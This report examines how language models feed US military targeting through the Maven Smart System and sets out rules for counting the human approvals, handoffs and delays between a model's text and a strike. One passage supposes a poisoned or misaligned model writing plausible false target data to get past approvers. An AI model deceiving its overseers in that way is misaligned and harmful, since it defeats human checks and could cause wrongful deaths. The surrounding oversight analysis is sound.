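# Counting the human decisions between a language model's output and a weapon strike

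## How language models enter military targeting, and what the count measures

A language model is an AI system that takes in and produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code, so that it can answer questions, summarize documents and draft plans on almost any subject. Its output can be text for people to read or commands for other software. Armed forces have begun to use such models in preparing strikes. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the US war against Iran, which began in February 2026, as the first combat in which the US military used generative AI on a large scale. AI of various kinds also helps with targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI.

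A language model's text does no damage until people read it, check it, make decisions and give orders, and software carries the result from one screen to the next. The number of people who must act on a false or harmful output before a weapon strikes depends on the job the armed force gives the model and on the steps that follow. That number can be counted for any particular arrangement.

Armed forces seldom use a language model by itself. They place it inside a decision-support system, software that gathers data, offers analysis or options, and passes on the decisions people make with it. Hospital prescribing software is a civilian example. It collects a patient's records, lists suitable drugs, warns of bad combinations and sends the doctor's choice to the pharmacy. A language model added to that software might summarize the records, while the list of drugs could still come from an older,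 separate program. Military systems mix old and new software in the same way.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A common US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army is looking for a truck that carries a rocket launcher. A drone films a vehicle of the right shape beside a barn (find). An analyst compares the film with a satellite image and works out the vehicle's exact coordinates (fix). The drone stays overhead in case the truck drives off (track). Staff decide whether the truck is a lawful and worthwhile target, choose an aircraft and a bomb for it, and ask a commander for permission (target). The aircraft releases the bomb (engage), and the drone films the wreck so that staff can judge whether to strike again (assess).

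The count ends when the munition strikes, which this report calls the weapon effect. Assessment comes afterwards, so it affects the count only when it leads to another strike.

### The Maven Smart System and its language layer

The US military's main decision-support system for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with the narrow aim of helping analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers wanted software that would point the analysts to objects worth a look. In *Written Statement for the Record*, given to a House subcommittee, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), called that idea correct but insufficient. Analysts still had to swivel between eight disconnected screens, so the program set out to replace those too. Stanley put the number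 of users at more than 50,000 in May 2026. That official figure is safer than the estimate of roughly 80,000 in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the most detailed public description of the system, in which the Washington research institute CSIS projects an older figure forward at the growth rate Palantir claims.

At Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Such a system can combine feeds including drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models label objects in images and mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen, and analysts review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detection and compares the time to strike, distance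 and fuel of the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. As CSIS describes them, none of these steps requires a language model.

Language models came later, through a separate layer that Palantir sells as its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list several tools in this layer. Maven Threads lets users question and analyze documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff without writing code build and release functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles satellite imagery, has said that the models help analysts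 interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action, and that they can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, detections from another company's AI went into Maven, where users could ask an assistant about them in ordinary language. A language model's answer may therefore rest on a label that a vision model got wrong.

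The model in this layer can be replaced. It was Anthropic's Claude until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon in 2026. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), by September Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael was telling reporters that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. A BBC report in October, published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Each model makes different mistakes, so an approver who has learned what to distrust in one has to learn again with the next.

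Because so much of Maven predates its language models, the presence of a model in the system does not show that the model's text led to a strike. Reports from the Iran war often conflated the two. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, wrote that the system containing Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. A reader cannot tell from this whether Claude wrote any of the suggestions, or whether computer vision found the targets and other software ranked them. The question became urgent after a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing 175 people according to Defense One (2026). The same article warned that accounts of Claude picking targets misread its role as one part of a larger system. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) likewise judged that it "appears mistaken" to treat Claude as the main driver of US target acquisition.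 In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, the blogger benvanroo, who disclaims any inside information, pointed out that Maven was a working, combat-tested system years before Claude was added.

An anonymous official's estimate suggests, however, that language models do more than make reports easier to write. The official told Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This estimate of speed cannot establish what happened in any particular strike. To determine how a model was used for a given target, an investigator would need a record of what the model wrote and which person or program used it next.

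How far the models can act without a person in between is also changing. In March 2026 Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Kahn said Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to "effectors", the things that produce a physical result such as a weapon's launch. An agent is a language model with tools and a memory that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out through other software, and looks at the result before planning the next. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, points out that such an agent could direct a second sensor at an object when the first gave a poor reading, and could decide for itself when to consult a person. Davidovic found no public evidence of how far armed forces have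 gone with this, but quotes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Stanley told Congress that his office was developing an agent project with the US command in Europe. These plans make Kahn's description a poor guide to later arrangements.

### Four uses and three quantities

A language model can enter the kill chain through four uses, which the launcher example illustrates.

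| Use of the model | What it might write about the launcher | Usual place in the kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence | A paragraph stating that two intercepted calls place the launcher at the farm | Find and fix |
| Proposing courses of action | Three ways to destroy the launcher, with the risks of each | Target |
| Nominating targets | An entry that puts the truck beside the barn forward for attack | Target, at the start |
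| Assigning weapons and units | A message that matches one aircraft and one bomb to the truck | Target, just before engage |

A course of action here means one proposed way to carry out a mission or a strike. The later a use comes in the chain, the fewer human decisions normally follow it. But a summary sent straight to someone already authorized to strike may have fewer human decisions left after it than a target nomination that still faces a week of review.

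CSIS raises a possible route outside all four, in which the government uses AI to write parts of Maven's own code. Neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. A fault in such code could affect every target the program handles, and people reviewing individual targets would not be reviewing the code.

For each use, the count records the number of approvals, the number of software handoffs, and the delay from the model's output to the weapon effect. A human decision after the output counts as an approval if the person has information about the target when making it and can stop the strike, and if the strike does not go ahead without that decision. A software handoff is a transfer of the output, or of something derived from it, from one system to another, whether automatically or by a person retyping it.

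Approvals come first because each one gives someone a chance to say no. Handoffs matter because information can change or get lost along the way. A summary may say "probably at the farm", while the form it is entered into has a field for coordinates but nowhere to record uncertainty. Maven has changed the handoffs considerably. Stanley has said that getting from identifying a target to acting on it once involved eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow and invited copying errors, but it also meant that a person handled the material at every transfer and might notice something odd. Delay also gives time for new information to arrive, such as a report that the truck has left or that a family has moved into the barn. It doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, since one can sit unexamined in a database for months.

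### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Public debate mostly describes human control with two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until a person acts, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. "In the loop" covers both a process in which ten officials examine a target over three days and one in which a single operator clicks once on a box that appeared a moment ago. The phrase also leaves open which decision the person makes. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box surrounds a truck is in the loop for the detection but may never learn that anyone plans to bomb the truck.

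US officials often promise that there will always be a human in the loop. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Pentagon policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to supervision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired general David Deptula calls human judgment of this kind "the standard that matters" and distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. This is reasonable as a principle, but an inspector could not measure it, because a commander who approves every item on a machine's list, at a few seconds each, could describe the machine as support.

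Manson's own reporting comes closer to a count. In 2023 and 2024, the people building Maven had a decision cycle with humans at six points. Maven was replacing people with computers at three of these points and making a person a supervisor at one. People kept their old role at two or three points, depending on whether the supervisor's point is among those three. The final decision to strike stayed with a human. Manson did not say at how many points a person could have stopped a strike, so the six points can't be counted as six approvals.

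The policy organization ARI argues that "on the loop" supervision turns into rubber-stamping when the machine works faster than a person can think. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defense. Five seconds is very little time to examine a target, but an inspector could check whether a force had followed the rule, which isn't possible when the rule says only that a human must be "in the loop" or "on the loop".

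### Errors and hostile aims

The usual reason to care about distance is that models make mistakes. ARI stresses that machine-learning systems can produce confident but wrong outputs, without warning the operator, when conditions differ from those in their training data. Similar failures can happen without AI. Manson recounts a case from Afghanistan in 2001 in which the battery ran out in a device US forces were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans using it. A language model that copies the wrong grid reference into a summary creates the same kind of danger, and every later approval is a chance to catch the error.

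The value of extra approvals depends on whether the approvers check independently. If each approver has a 50% chance of catching a given error, the error gets past one approver half the time and past three independent approvers one time in eight. If all three read only the same faulty summary, the second and third may add almost nothing.

A model might also pursue aims that its users do not share, either because its training produced them unintentionally or because somebody tampered with it. Michael raised the second possibility in a podcast that Fortune (2026) reported on, where he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", train it to hallucinate on purpose or instruct it to disobey. He was describing a risk, not an incident. Ordinary errors can fall almost anywhere, and some are absurd enough for a tired reader to notice. A model working against its users could instead produce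 falsehoods likely to pass, such as a believable location in the correct format at the busiest hour of the night. The one-in-two chance of detection would then be far too high. Distance still limits such a model, because with several approvals ahead of it, it has to mislead several people, some of whom may have sources it cannot affect. With one approval, it has to mislead only one person, and if its output goes to a weapon as a command without approval, it does not have to mislead anyone.

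## Rules for counting approvals, handoffs and delays

Two investigators who study the same arrangement should arrive at the same count, so they need to agree on which piece of text to follow, which routes to include and which human actions qualify as approvals. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the output. The investigator picks one piece of text that the model produced and notes the time, for instance the paragraph that places the rocket launcher at the farm, written at 14:10.
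2. Confirm that the output feeds the next step. Some person or program must have used the text or, in a system not yet in service, must be able to use it.
3. Draw every permitted path from the output to the weapon effect, with a box for each person and each system and an arrow for each transfer.
4. Count the approvals, the software handoffs and the delay along each path.
5. Report the shortest path, which is the permitted route with the fewest approvals, and the usual path.

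When a model writes more than one text about the same target, each text gets its own count. For example, a model might summarize the intercepted calls in the morning and draft the nomination at noon. People who acted between those times could catch a mistake in the summary but not one in the nomination. A check by a second model does not count as an approval, because approvals are human decisions by definition.

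Reports from the Iran war often make the mistake of crediting a model with targets because it is part of the system. Investigators can avoid this by confirming that somebody used the model's text. A passage copied into a target folder would confirm it, as would a log showing that one program sent the text to another. If nobody used the text, it could not have contributed to a strike, and the investigator can stop there.

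The drawing has to include routes that staff rarely take, such as the urgent procedure for a launcher about to fire, or the delegation that applies while the commander is asleep. If two officers must both agree, both are on the same path, but if either can agree alone, the drawing splits into two paths with one officer on each. If the software allows a route that the orders forbid, that route belongs in a separate note because somebody under pressure may take it, but the shortest path must be one the orders allow.

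Reporting the two paths separately is better than reporting an average. If a force sends 95 of every 100 strikes past four approvers and the other five past only one, the average is 3.85 approvals. No strike had that number of approvals, and a reader given only the average can't tell that in five strikes one officer's mistake was enough to let a wrongful strike go ahead.

Each path has three figures: the number of approvals, the number of handoffs with the automatic ones in brackets, and the delay. For example, 2 / 4 (3) / 35 min means two approvals, four handoffs of which three are automatic, and 35 minutes between the model's text and the munition striking. The figures stay separate because combining them into one score would require guessing how much extra time makes up for a missing approval.

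An investigator can count a handoff between systems whenever the receiving software keeps its own copy of a record, because a correction to the original may never reach that copy. Moving between two screens that show the same record does not count. A program that keeps everything in one shared record, as Maven aims to do, can therefore have very few handoffs even when many people work on a target.

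### The four tests of an approval

The definition of an approval breaks down into four tests, and a human decision has to pass all of them:

- The decision comes after the model's output.
- The person can stop the strike.
- The person sees information about the target.
- The weapon does not strike if the person does nothing.

The timing matters because nobody can catch an error in a text that does not exist yet.

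A person counts as an approver, rather than an adviser, if they have the power to stop the strike. A military lawyer is an approver if the order needs their signature, but an adviser if the commander may overrule them. Stopping the strike means stopping it along the path under study. An analyst who leaves the model's paragraph out of the target folder has stopped the strike in this sense, even if another unit later finds the same launcher and bombs it on separate evidence.

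Information about the target means anything that helps the person judge whether the object is correctly identified in the order, such as an image, a description, the evidence behind the nomination, or a note on who lives nearby. It may come from the model, so an officer who has read only the model's paragraph still counts as an approver. How far to trust that approval is a separate judgment.

The condition about doing nothing is there because people fall asleep, radio links fail and screens fill up with other work. These failures prevent a strike if the weapon needs someone's approval to fire, but allow it if the weapon fires unless someone objects.

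### Hard cases

Software may ask one officer to confirm the target, then the weapon, then the release. These three confirmations count as one approval. They protect against accidental clicks, but an officer who misread the evidence at the first prompt will probably still be misreading it ten seconds later. The count stays at one even if the officer returns an hour later with new drone footage. That second look is worth noting beside the count, but it doesn't add to it, because an auditor can check how many people decided far more easily than how many times someone reconsidered the evidence.

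When a commander signs a list of fifty targets, the signature counts as one approval for each target, provided that the list gives information about each one. The investigator follows one target at a time, so the signature never counts as fifty approvals. If the commander sees only a total, such as "fifty targets, twelve of them launchers", the signature doesn't count as an approval for any of them. If the software only lets the commander accept or reject the whole list, the approval still counts, because the commander can stop any strike on the list by rejecting all fifty. The investigator should record this restriction and the length of the list, because a commander who signs after ten minutes has had an average of twelve seconds per target.

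With a veto, the screen might show a target and a thirty-second countdown, and the weapon fires at zero unless the operator presses a button. This doesn't count as an approval, because the weapon fires even if nobody is at the screen. The investigator still lists vetoes beside the triple, because an alert operator can use one to prevent a wrongful strike.

A standing authorization is permission given in advance to strike anything that meets set conditions, such as any rocket launcher inside a marked area. It does not count as an approval, because the commander signed it before the model wrote anything and without knowing about the specific target. An officer's later decision that a target meets the conditions does count, if the weapon cannot fire until they make it. If software matches the target to the conditions and sends the order, the path may have no approvals.

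Gun crews are harder to classify. Suppose a howitzer crew receives a grid reference, a type of shell and a number of rounds. The crew acts after the output, can refuse, and must act for the gun to fire. But the crew cannot tell from a grid reference whether a launcher or a family is at the location, so it has no basis for objecting to the target. The investigator therefore records the crew's action as an execution step without target information. This step is listed separately because a crew with a map can still notice coordinates that fall on its own side's position, the error that killed Americans in Afghanistan in 2001. By contrast, a drone pilot who watches the target through a camera until release, and is free to hold fire, counts as an approver.

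An analyst who retypes the model's text into another system always performs a handoff. The analyst also gives an approval if the job involves reading the text, judging it and being allowed to discard it. A clerk with orders to enter every message as it arrives has no authority to leave one out, so the clerk's retyping counts only as a handoff. Written instructions or a record of discarded entries can show which case applies.

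### A worked example

A hypothetical artillery unit keeps its target folders in one system, its strike orders in a second and its gun data in a third. One afternoon, the unit strikes a launcher.

| Time | Event | Entry in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | The model finishes its summary | Delay begins |
| 14:30 | An analyst, free to discard the summary, pastes it into a target folder | Approval, and a handoff by hand |
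| 15:20 | A targeting officer reads the folder and validates the target | Approval |
| 15:20 | The folder software copies the entry to the command post's system | Automatic handoff |
| 16:05 | The commander reads the entry and approves the strike | Approval |
| 16:05 | The command post's system sends the order to the artillery system | Automatic handoff |
| 16:12 | The crew fires on the grid reference | Execution step without target information |
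| 16:13 | The shell lands | Delay ends |

The triple is 3 / 3 (2) / 2 h 3 min, with one execution step listed beside it. A spokesperson could truthfully say that the strike needed four people after the model wrote its summary, but only three of them had any grounds to object to the target.

This is the unit's usual path. Suppose its orders also let the targeting officer send a strike order straight from the folder to the guns when a launcher is about to fire, and that this has taken nine minutes in exercises. This path skips the commander and the command post's system, so the shortest path is 2 / 2 (1) / 9 min.

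A small software change could shorten both. If an update lets the model write directly into the target folder, the analyst's approval disappears and the first handoff becomes automatic. The usual path then has two approvals and three automatic handoffs, although no order has changed and the officer and the commander may see no difference on their screens.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The closest thing to an official US standard is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012. The latest update that the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March 2026 was from January 2023. The directive's central rule, which Manson cited, is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must ensure that the people in charge of them can apply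 "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It doesn't specify a number of people or a minimum time.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text had dropped the word "shall", which indicates a legal obligation. One minimum for every weapon would be impractical, because a ship with missiles seconds away cannot wait for three officers to approve its response, whereas a planned strike on a building can. The directive already exempts from its senior review certain supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. But the need for speed in some cases doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not state a number for each weapon or use.

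The directive's categories translate fairly well into the terms of the count.

| Term in the directive | Meaning | What the operator adds to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | One approval, if the operator selects after the model's output and sees information about the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement | One veto, no approval |
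| Autonomous weapon system without such supervision | Selects and engages targets by itself after activation | Neither |

According to a 2026 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, people routinely conflate these categories. The first two rows differ as an approval differs from a veto, which is easy to miss when an official describes both as having a human involved.

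The directive and the counting rules agree on standing authorizations. The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as a model of tank. An operator who picks "any tank of this model" has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. The directive is looser than the counting rules about groups. It lets an operator select a whole formation without looking at each vehicle, whereas the rules count a commander's signature on a list only for entries that come with information.

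The count leaves out approvals of a type of weapon. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the system before formal development, and three must approve it again before the force fields it, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need. Officials give these six approvals before any model has produced output about a particular target, so none counts as approval of a strike. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this senior review from the legal review of whether a weapon could be lawfully used and from the testing of what it can actually do. It also points out that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than its developer needs to produce the next version. When that happens, the people who review individual targets have to catch more of the new version's mistakes.

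A larger gap is that the directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", and there is a strong case that this exclusion covers a language model that summarizes intercepts inside decision-support software. Even within a semi-autonomous weapon, software may point out potential targets to the operator, rank selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. An investigator can count approvals however the software is legally classified, because the count starts from a piece of text.

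The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update within 90 days, by about September 3, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised text by early December, though it may have issued one without releasing it. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as current and revision as a proposed remedy for slow procurement.

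The memorandum sets no number either. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A veto would satisfy that definition, and perhaps so would a correction made after the first wrongful strike. If the revised directive relies on this term, a path with no approvals could comply. Senator Mark Kelly has pushed for firmer language in Congress. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. That authority could still mean one approval, five approvals, or a standing authorization signed a month before the strike.

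### Meaningful human control

The usual phrase in the international debate is "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organization Article 36 with making it central to the discussion through a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. A commander who approves a campaign or a category of target has not thereby controlled an individual attack, so the counting rules do not treat a standing authorization as control over one either.

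People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about where that control should apply. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, the International Committee of the Red Cross applies it to a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting targets and attacking them. This starts too late for a language model, because a false sentence in a morning summary can determine which truck an officer selects in the afternoon, even when the weapon's own functions are working perfectly.

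Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, offers a better guide to where the counting should begin. In a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof questioned the common assumption that control over ordinary crewed weapons is meaningful because an operator handles them directly. Ekelhof tested this assumption against the human role in one targeting mission and argued that control is spread over the whole targeting process. The invented artillery unit fits this argument because the gun crew knows least about the target, and the judgment lies with the analyst, the officer and the commander. Someone who inspected only the moment of firing would find a human there but miss all three approvals.

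An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reaches a similar position from the history of the phrase. It argues that the phrase's earliest version never required physical control over the weapon, and that human control is better understood as layers of systems, processes and doctrine that extend well beyond a single engagement.

If control is spread this widely, though, starting the count at the model's output may exclude important decisions. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks whether its operator had meaningful control. The article calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the developers, the designers and the campaign planner who authorized strikes in remote areas in advance. The triple would leave them out too, although the planner's authorization may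 well have mattered more to the six deaths than anything the operator did.

The count leaves out standing authorizations and system reviews because they can make errors rarer but cannot catch a particular false sentence that a model writes later. This limits what anyone can infer from the count. A well-tested model whose output needs two approvals might lead to fewer wrongful strikes than an untested one whose output needs four. An investigator should therefore list the standing authorizations and system reviews, with their dates, next to the triple, so that a reader can see who set the conditions as well as who could have refused.

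In a discussion of meaningful human control, Ekelhof (2019), *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice" and concluded that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The concept is difficult partly because calling control "meaningful" is a judgment. Two people can agree that a path has one approval, two automatic handoffs and a nine-minute delay, and still disagree about whether that is enough control to permit the strike.

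## The approvals in US targeting before a language model is added

US doctrine names the stages of targeting and the people responsible for them, but it doesn't give the number of approvals. A reader can count them by applying the four tests to each decision. The main source is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations that combine several services. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise, and it allows them to delegate several of the decisions to subordinates. The same stages can therefore involve one approver or half a dozen, so the count for each path is a range.

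The baseline has no model output to count from, so the count starts when a person, such as an analyst or a soldier watching the target, first proposes a particular object for attack. A model used before that point, for example to write an intelligence summary, may have more human decisions between its output and the strike than the baseline shows, while one used later to pick the bomb will have fewer.

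### The 72-hour air cycle

Suppose staff want to bomb the depot that supplies rockets to the launcher at the farm. The depot will not move, so they can use deliberate targeting, which means striking targets planned in advance. For aircraft, this usually runs through the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's priorities into an air tasking order, a list of missions for a 24-hour period. The companion manual, *Joint Air Operations* (2019), calls a 72-hour cycle "fairly standard". Staff start a new order every day, so a headquarters is usually working on at least five orders at once, including the one its aircraft are flying and the one whose results its staff are assessing.

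*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from a Georgetown University research center, traces this timeline to the Vietnam War. It also lists the timeline's hours, counted back from the start of the day of the strikes.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Staff work | Decision about a particular target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Planners turn the commander's priorities into a directive | None |
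| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Staff research, screen and rank targets | Joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Specialists match munitions and aircraft to targets | Air commander approves the attack plan |
| Production of the order | 18 to 12 | A team adds call signs, frequencies and refueling times | None |
| Unit planning | 12 to 0 | Crews plan routes and study their targets | Possibly the mission commander |
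| Execution | 0, then 24 hours of flying | Controllers follow events and redirect aircraft | Possibly the aircrew |

A strike late on the execution day comes almost 96 hours after work on the guidance began. The second and third stages overlap because planners can start work from a draft target list before anyone has approved it.

At the guidance stage, the joint force commander, the general or admiral running the operation, sets priorities for the forces. Nobody approves a particular target yet, but the commander also decides who may validate targets and who may approve the final list, which largely determines how many approvers each later target will have.

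Much of the work on the depot may have been done before the targeting cycle began. Regional commands keep databases of possible targets, and analysts build an electronic folder for each one. Two checks, vetting and validation, can follow, but only validation adds to the count.

In vetting, the commander asks the intelligence agencies whether the object is what the analyst believes it to be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list nine bodies that should take part at a minimum, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Vetting is optional, and the manual reserves it for objects that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that may also have a civilian use. It does not add an approval, because the agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target". Even if all nine doubted that the building was a depot, a commander who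 was still satisfied that the strike was lawful could order it.

Validation is a decision in which a board or similar body checks whether the depot fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may use its weapons. Only validated targets go onto the joint target list. The board's decision counts as one approval however many people sit on the board, unless its rules let each member block a target.

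Between hours 60 and 36, the commanders of the land, sea and air forces nominate validated targets for that day's order. If the land commander wants someone else's aircraft to bomb the depot, the decision to nominate it is an approval, because the depot can't enter that day's plan by this path without a nomination. A targeting effects team at the air headquarters then screens the nominations, ranks them, and draws a line at roughly the number that the available aircraft can attack. Most of this is staff work, because the line is only an estimate and somebody else approves the team's draft. But *Joint Air Operations* also assigns the team to validate targets for air attack, so the team's chief counts as an approver wherever local rules allow the team to reject a nomination.

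The joint force commander can approve the resulting list, reject it, or approve it with changes. As with any signed list, the signature approves only the targets that the commander has information about, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that one cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. The commander may also delegate the review or the approval to a coordination board. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample agenda for the board puts approval of the list last, after the previous day's results, the commander's intent and the plans of each force. The Joint Chiefs also want the board to take a "macro-level view" and stay out of tactical detail. An investigator would need the slides from the meeting to know whether anyone there could have recognized a wrong target.

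From hour 48 to hour 18, specialists choose aim points, munitions and fuzes, and planners match these to aircraft, escorts and tankers. The air commander approves the resulting master air attack plan, and the headquarters issues it about 24 hours before execution. This is another approval if the commander sees what the targets are. But the plan is normally a graphic of the forces required, so it could show only, for example, that four aircraft will fly north at dawn with one tanker.

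Releasing the order adds no approval, because the manuals treat it as distributing a plan that the air commander has already approved. If local rules require an officer to sign the order first, the signature counts as an approval only if that officer sees information about the targets. An officer who checks only call signs and radio frequencies has no basis for questioning the choice of the depot as a target.

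The flying units then have about twelve hours to plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want unit planners to receive detailed information about each target and the reasons for its selection, so a crew may know the depot well by takeoff. They also restate the law-of-war rule that a force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful objective. The crew is an approver if it can see the depot and hold fire, but not if it drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on coordinates alone. The same test applies to the mission commander, who leads the group of aircraft. If the weapon is a cruise missile, nobody flies to the target, and the last person with grounds to object may be the air commander a day earlier.

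### How delegation changes the air count

Delegation can raise or lower the number of approvals. Joint force commanders are responsible for validating targets and approving the target list unless they delegate those tasks. A commander who does both counts as one approval, because the rules are to count people, not signatures. The air commander's approval of the attack plan brings the count to two. If the joint force commander delegates validation to a deputy who chairs a board, the count rises to three. If the joint force commander delegates both validation and list approval to the air commander, who also approves the attack plan, the count falls to one.

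Doctrine permits this last arrangement, since a joint force commander may delegate both decisions and may choose the commander of one of the forces to chair the board. Air commanders often hold more than one post. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting*, the commander of Air Force forces in an operation and the commander of all joint air forces in that operation are "nearly always the same individual".

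The lowest count for a planned air strike is therefore one, when the air commander holds all three authorities, the air commander's staff proposed the depot, and the weapon is a missile or a bomb dropped on coordinates. The highest count is seven: the land commander who nominates the depot, the chair of the validation board, the chief of the targeting effects team, the joint force commander, the air commander, the mission commander and the aircrew. The crew counts as one unless its orders require two members to agree.

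A reasonable estimate for an ordinary planned strike is three or four approvals before takeoff. They would come from the validation board, the joint force commander, the air commander and, if another force asked for the strike, that force's commander. The estimate rests on a guess about which delegations are common, so an investigator who has the orders for a particular operation should use those instead.

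### Collateral damage, legal review and the no-strike list

Staff also estimate collateral damage, consult lawyers and check a list of protected places. Officials often mention these safeguards when describing how carefully a force chooses its targets, but only some of the safeguards give anyone the power to stop a strike.

A collateral damage estimate predicts the harm to civilians and their property from using a given weapon on a given aim point. Trained and certified staff normally produce it while choosing the weapon. If they expect the damage to exceed the limits set for the region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president, which adds an approval. A high estimate does not stop the strike by itself, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by numbers alone. If an analyst doesn't know that families live beside a targeted depot, the estimate comes out too low,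 and the case never reaches the senior official who might have asked about them.

The commander's military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and of the forces that will strike them. Under the manual, the lawyer must be immediately available, and commanders at all levels should ask for legal advice. The manual doesn't require the lawyer's signature, so the lawyer is an adviser unless local orders make legal approval mandatory. Still, few commanders would order a strike that their lawyer had called illegal.

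The no-strike list names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A commander cannot lawfully authorize an attack on a listed place until someone has requested its removal from the list and an official has agreed. That official is an extra approver for that target. Checking the list is not an approval, because the checker only compares the target with a record and makes no judgment. The list also has to be kept current, since a check cannot flag a school that opened after the last update.

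A separate restricted target list covers lawful targets that come with conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A unit that wants to exceed a condition needs an additional approval from the headquarters that set it.

### Dynamic targeting

Suppose a drone spots the launcher itself, getting ready to fire. It may be gone within the hour, so the staff use dynamic targeting, which is for targets found too late for the scheduled cycle. Most of the decisions come in "target", the fourth of the kill chain's six steps. Operations staff validate the launcher against the commander's guidance and the law, check for restrictions, estimate collateral damage and propose a weapon. Someone with the authority then approves the attack. One officer in the operations center may both validate the target and approve the attack, in which case the two decisions count as one approval.

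The general standards for intelligence are the same as for a planned strike, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know such a target in less detail before the attack. The amount of earlier work depends on the target. Staff may be seeing a launcher for the first time, or they may have validated it weeks ago and planned the strike without setting a time, so that only the order to attack remains. If they have already validated it, that validation counts in the baseline, which starts when somebody first proposed the launcher. It would not count for a model that described the launcher from this afternoon's drone film, because the validation came before the model's output.

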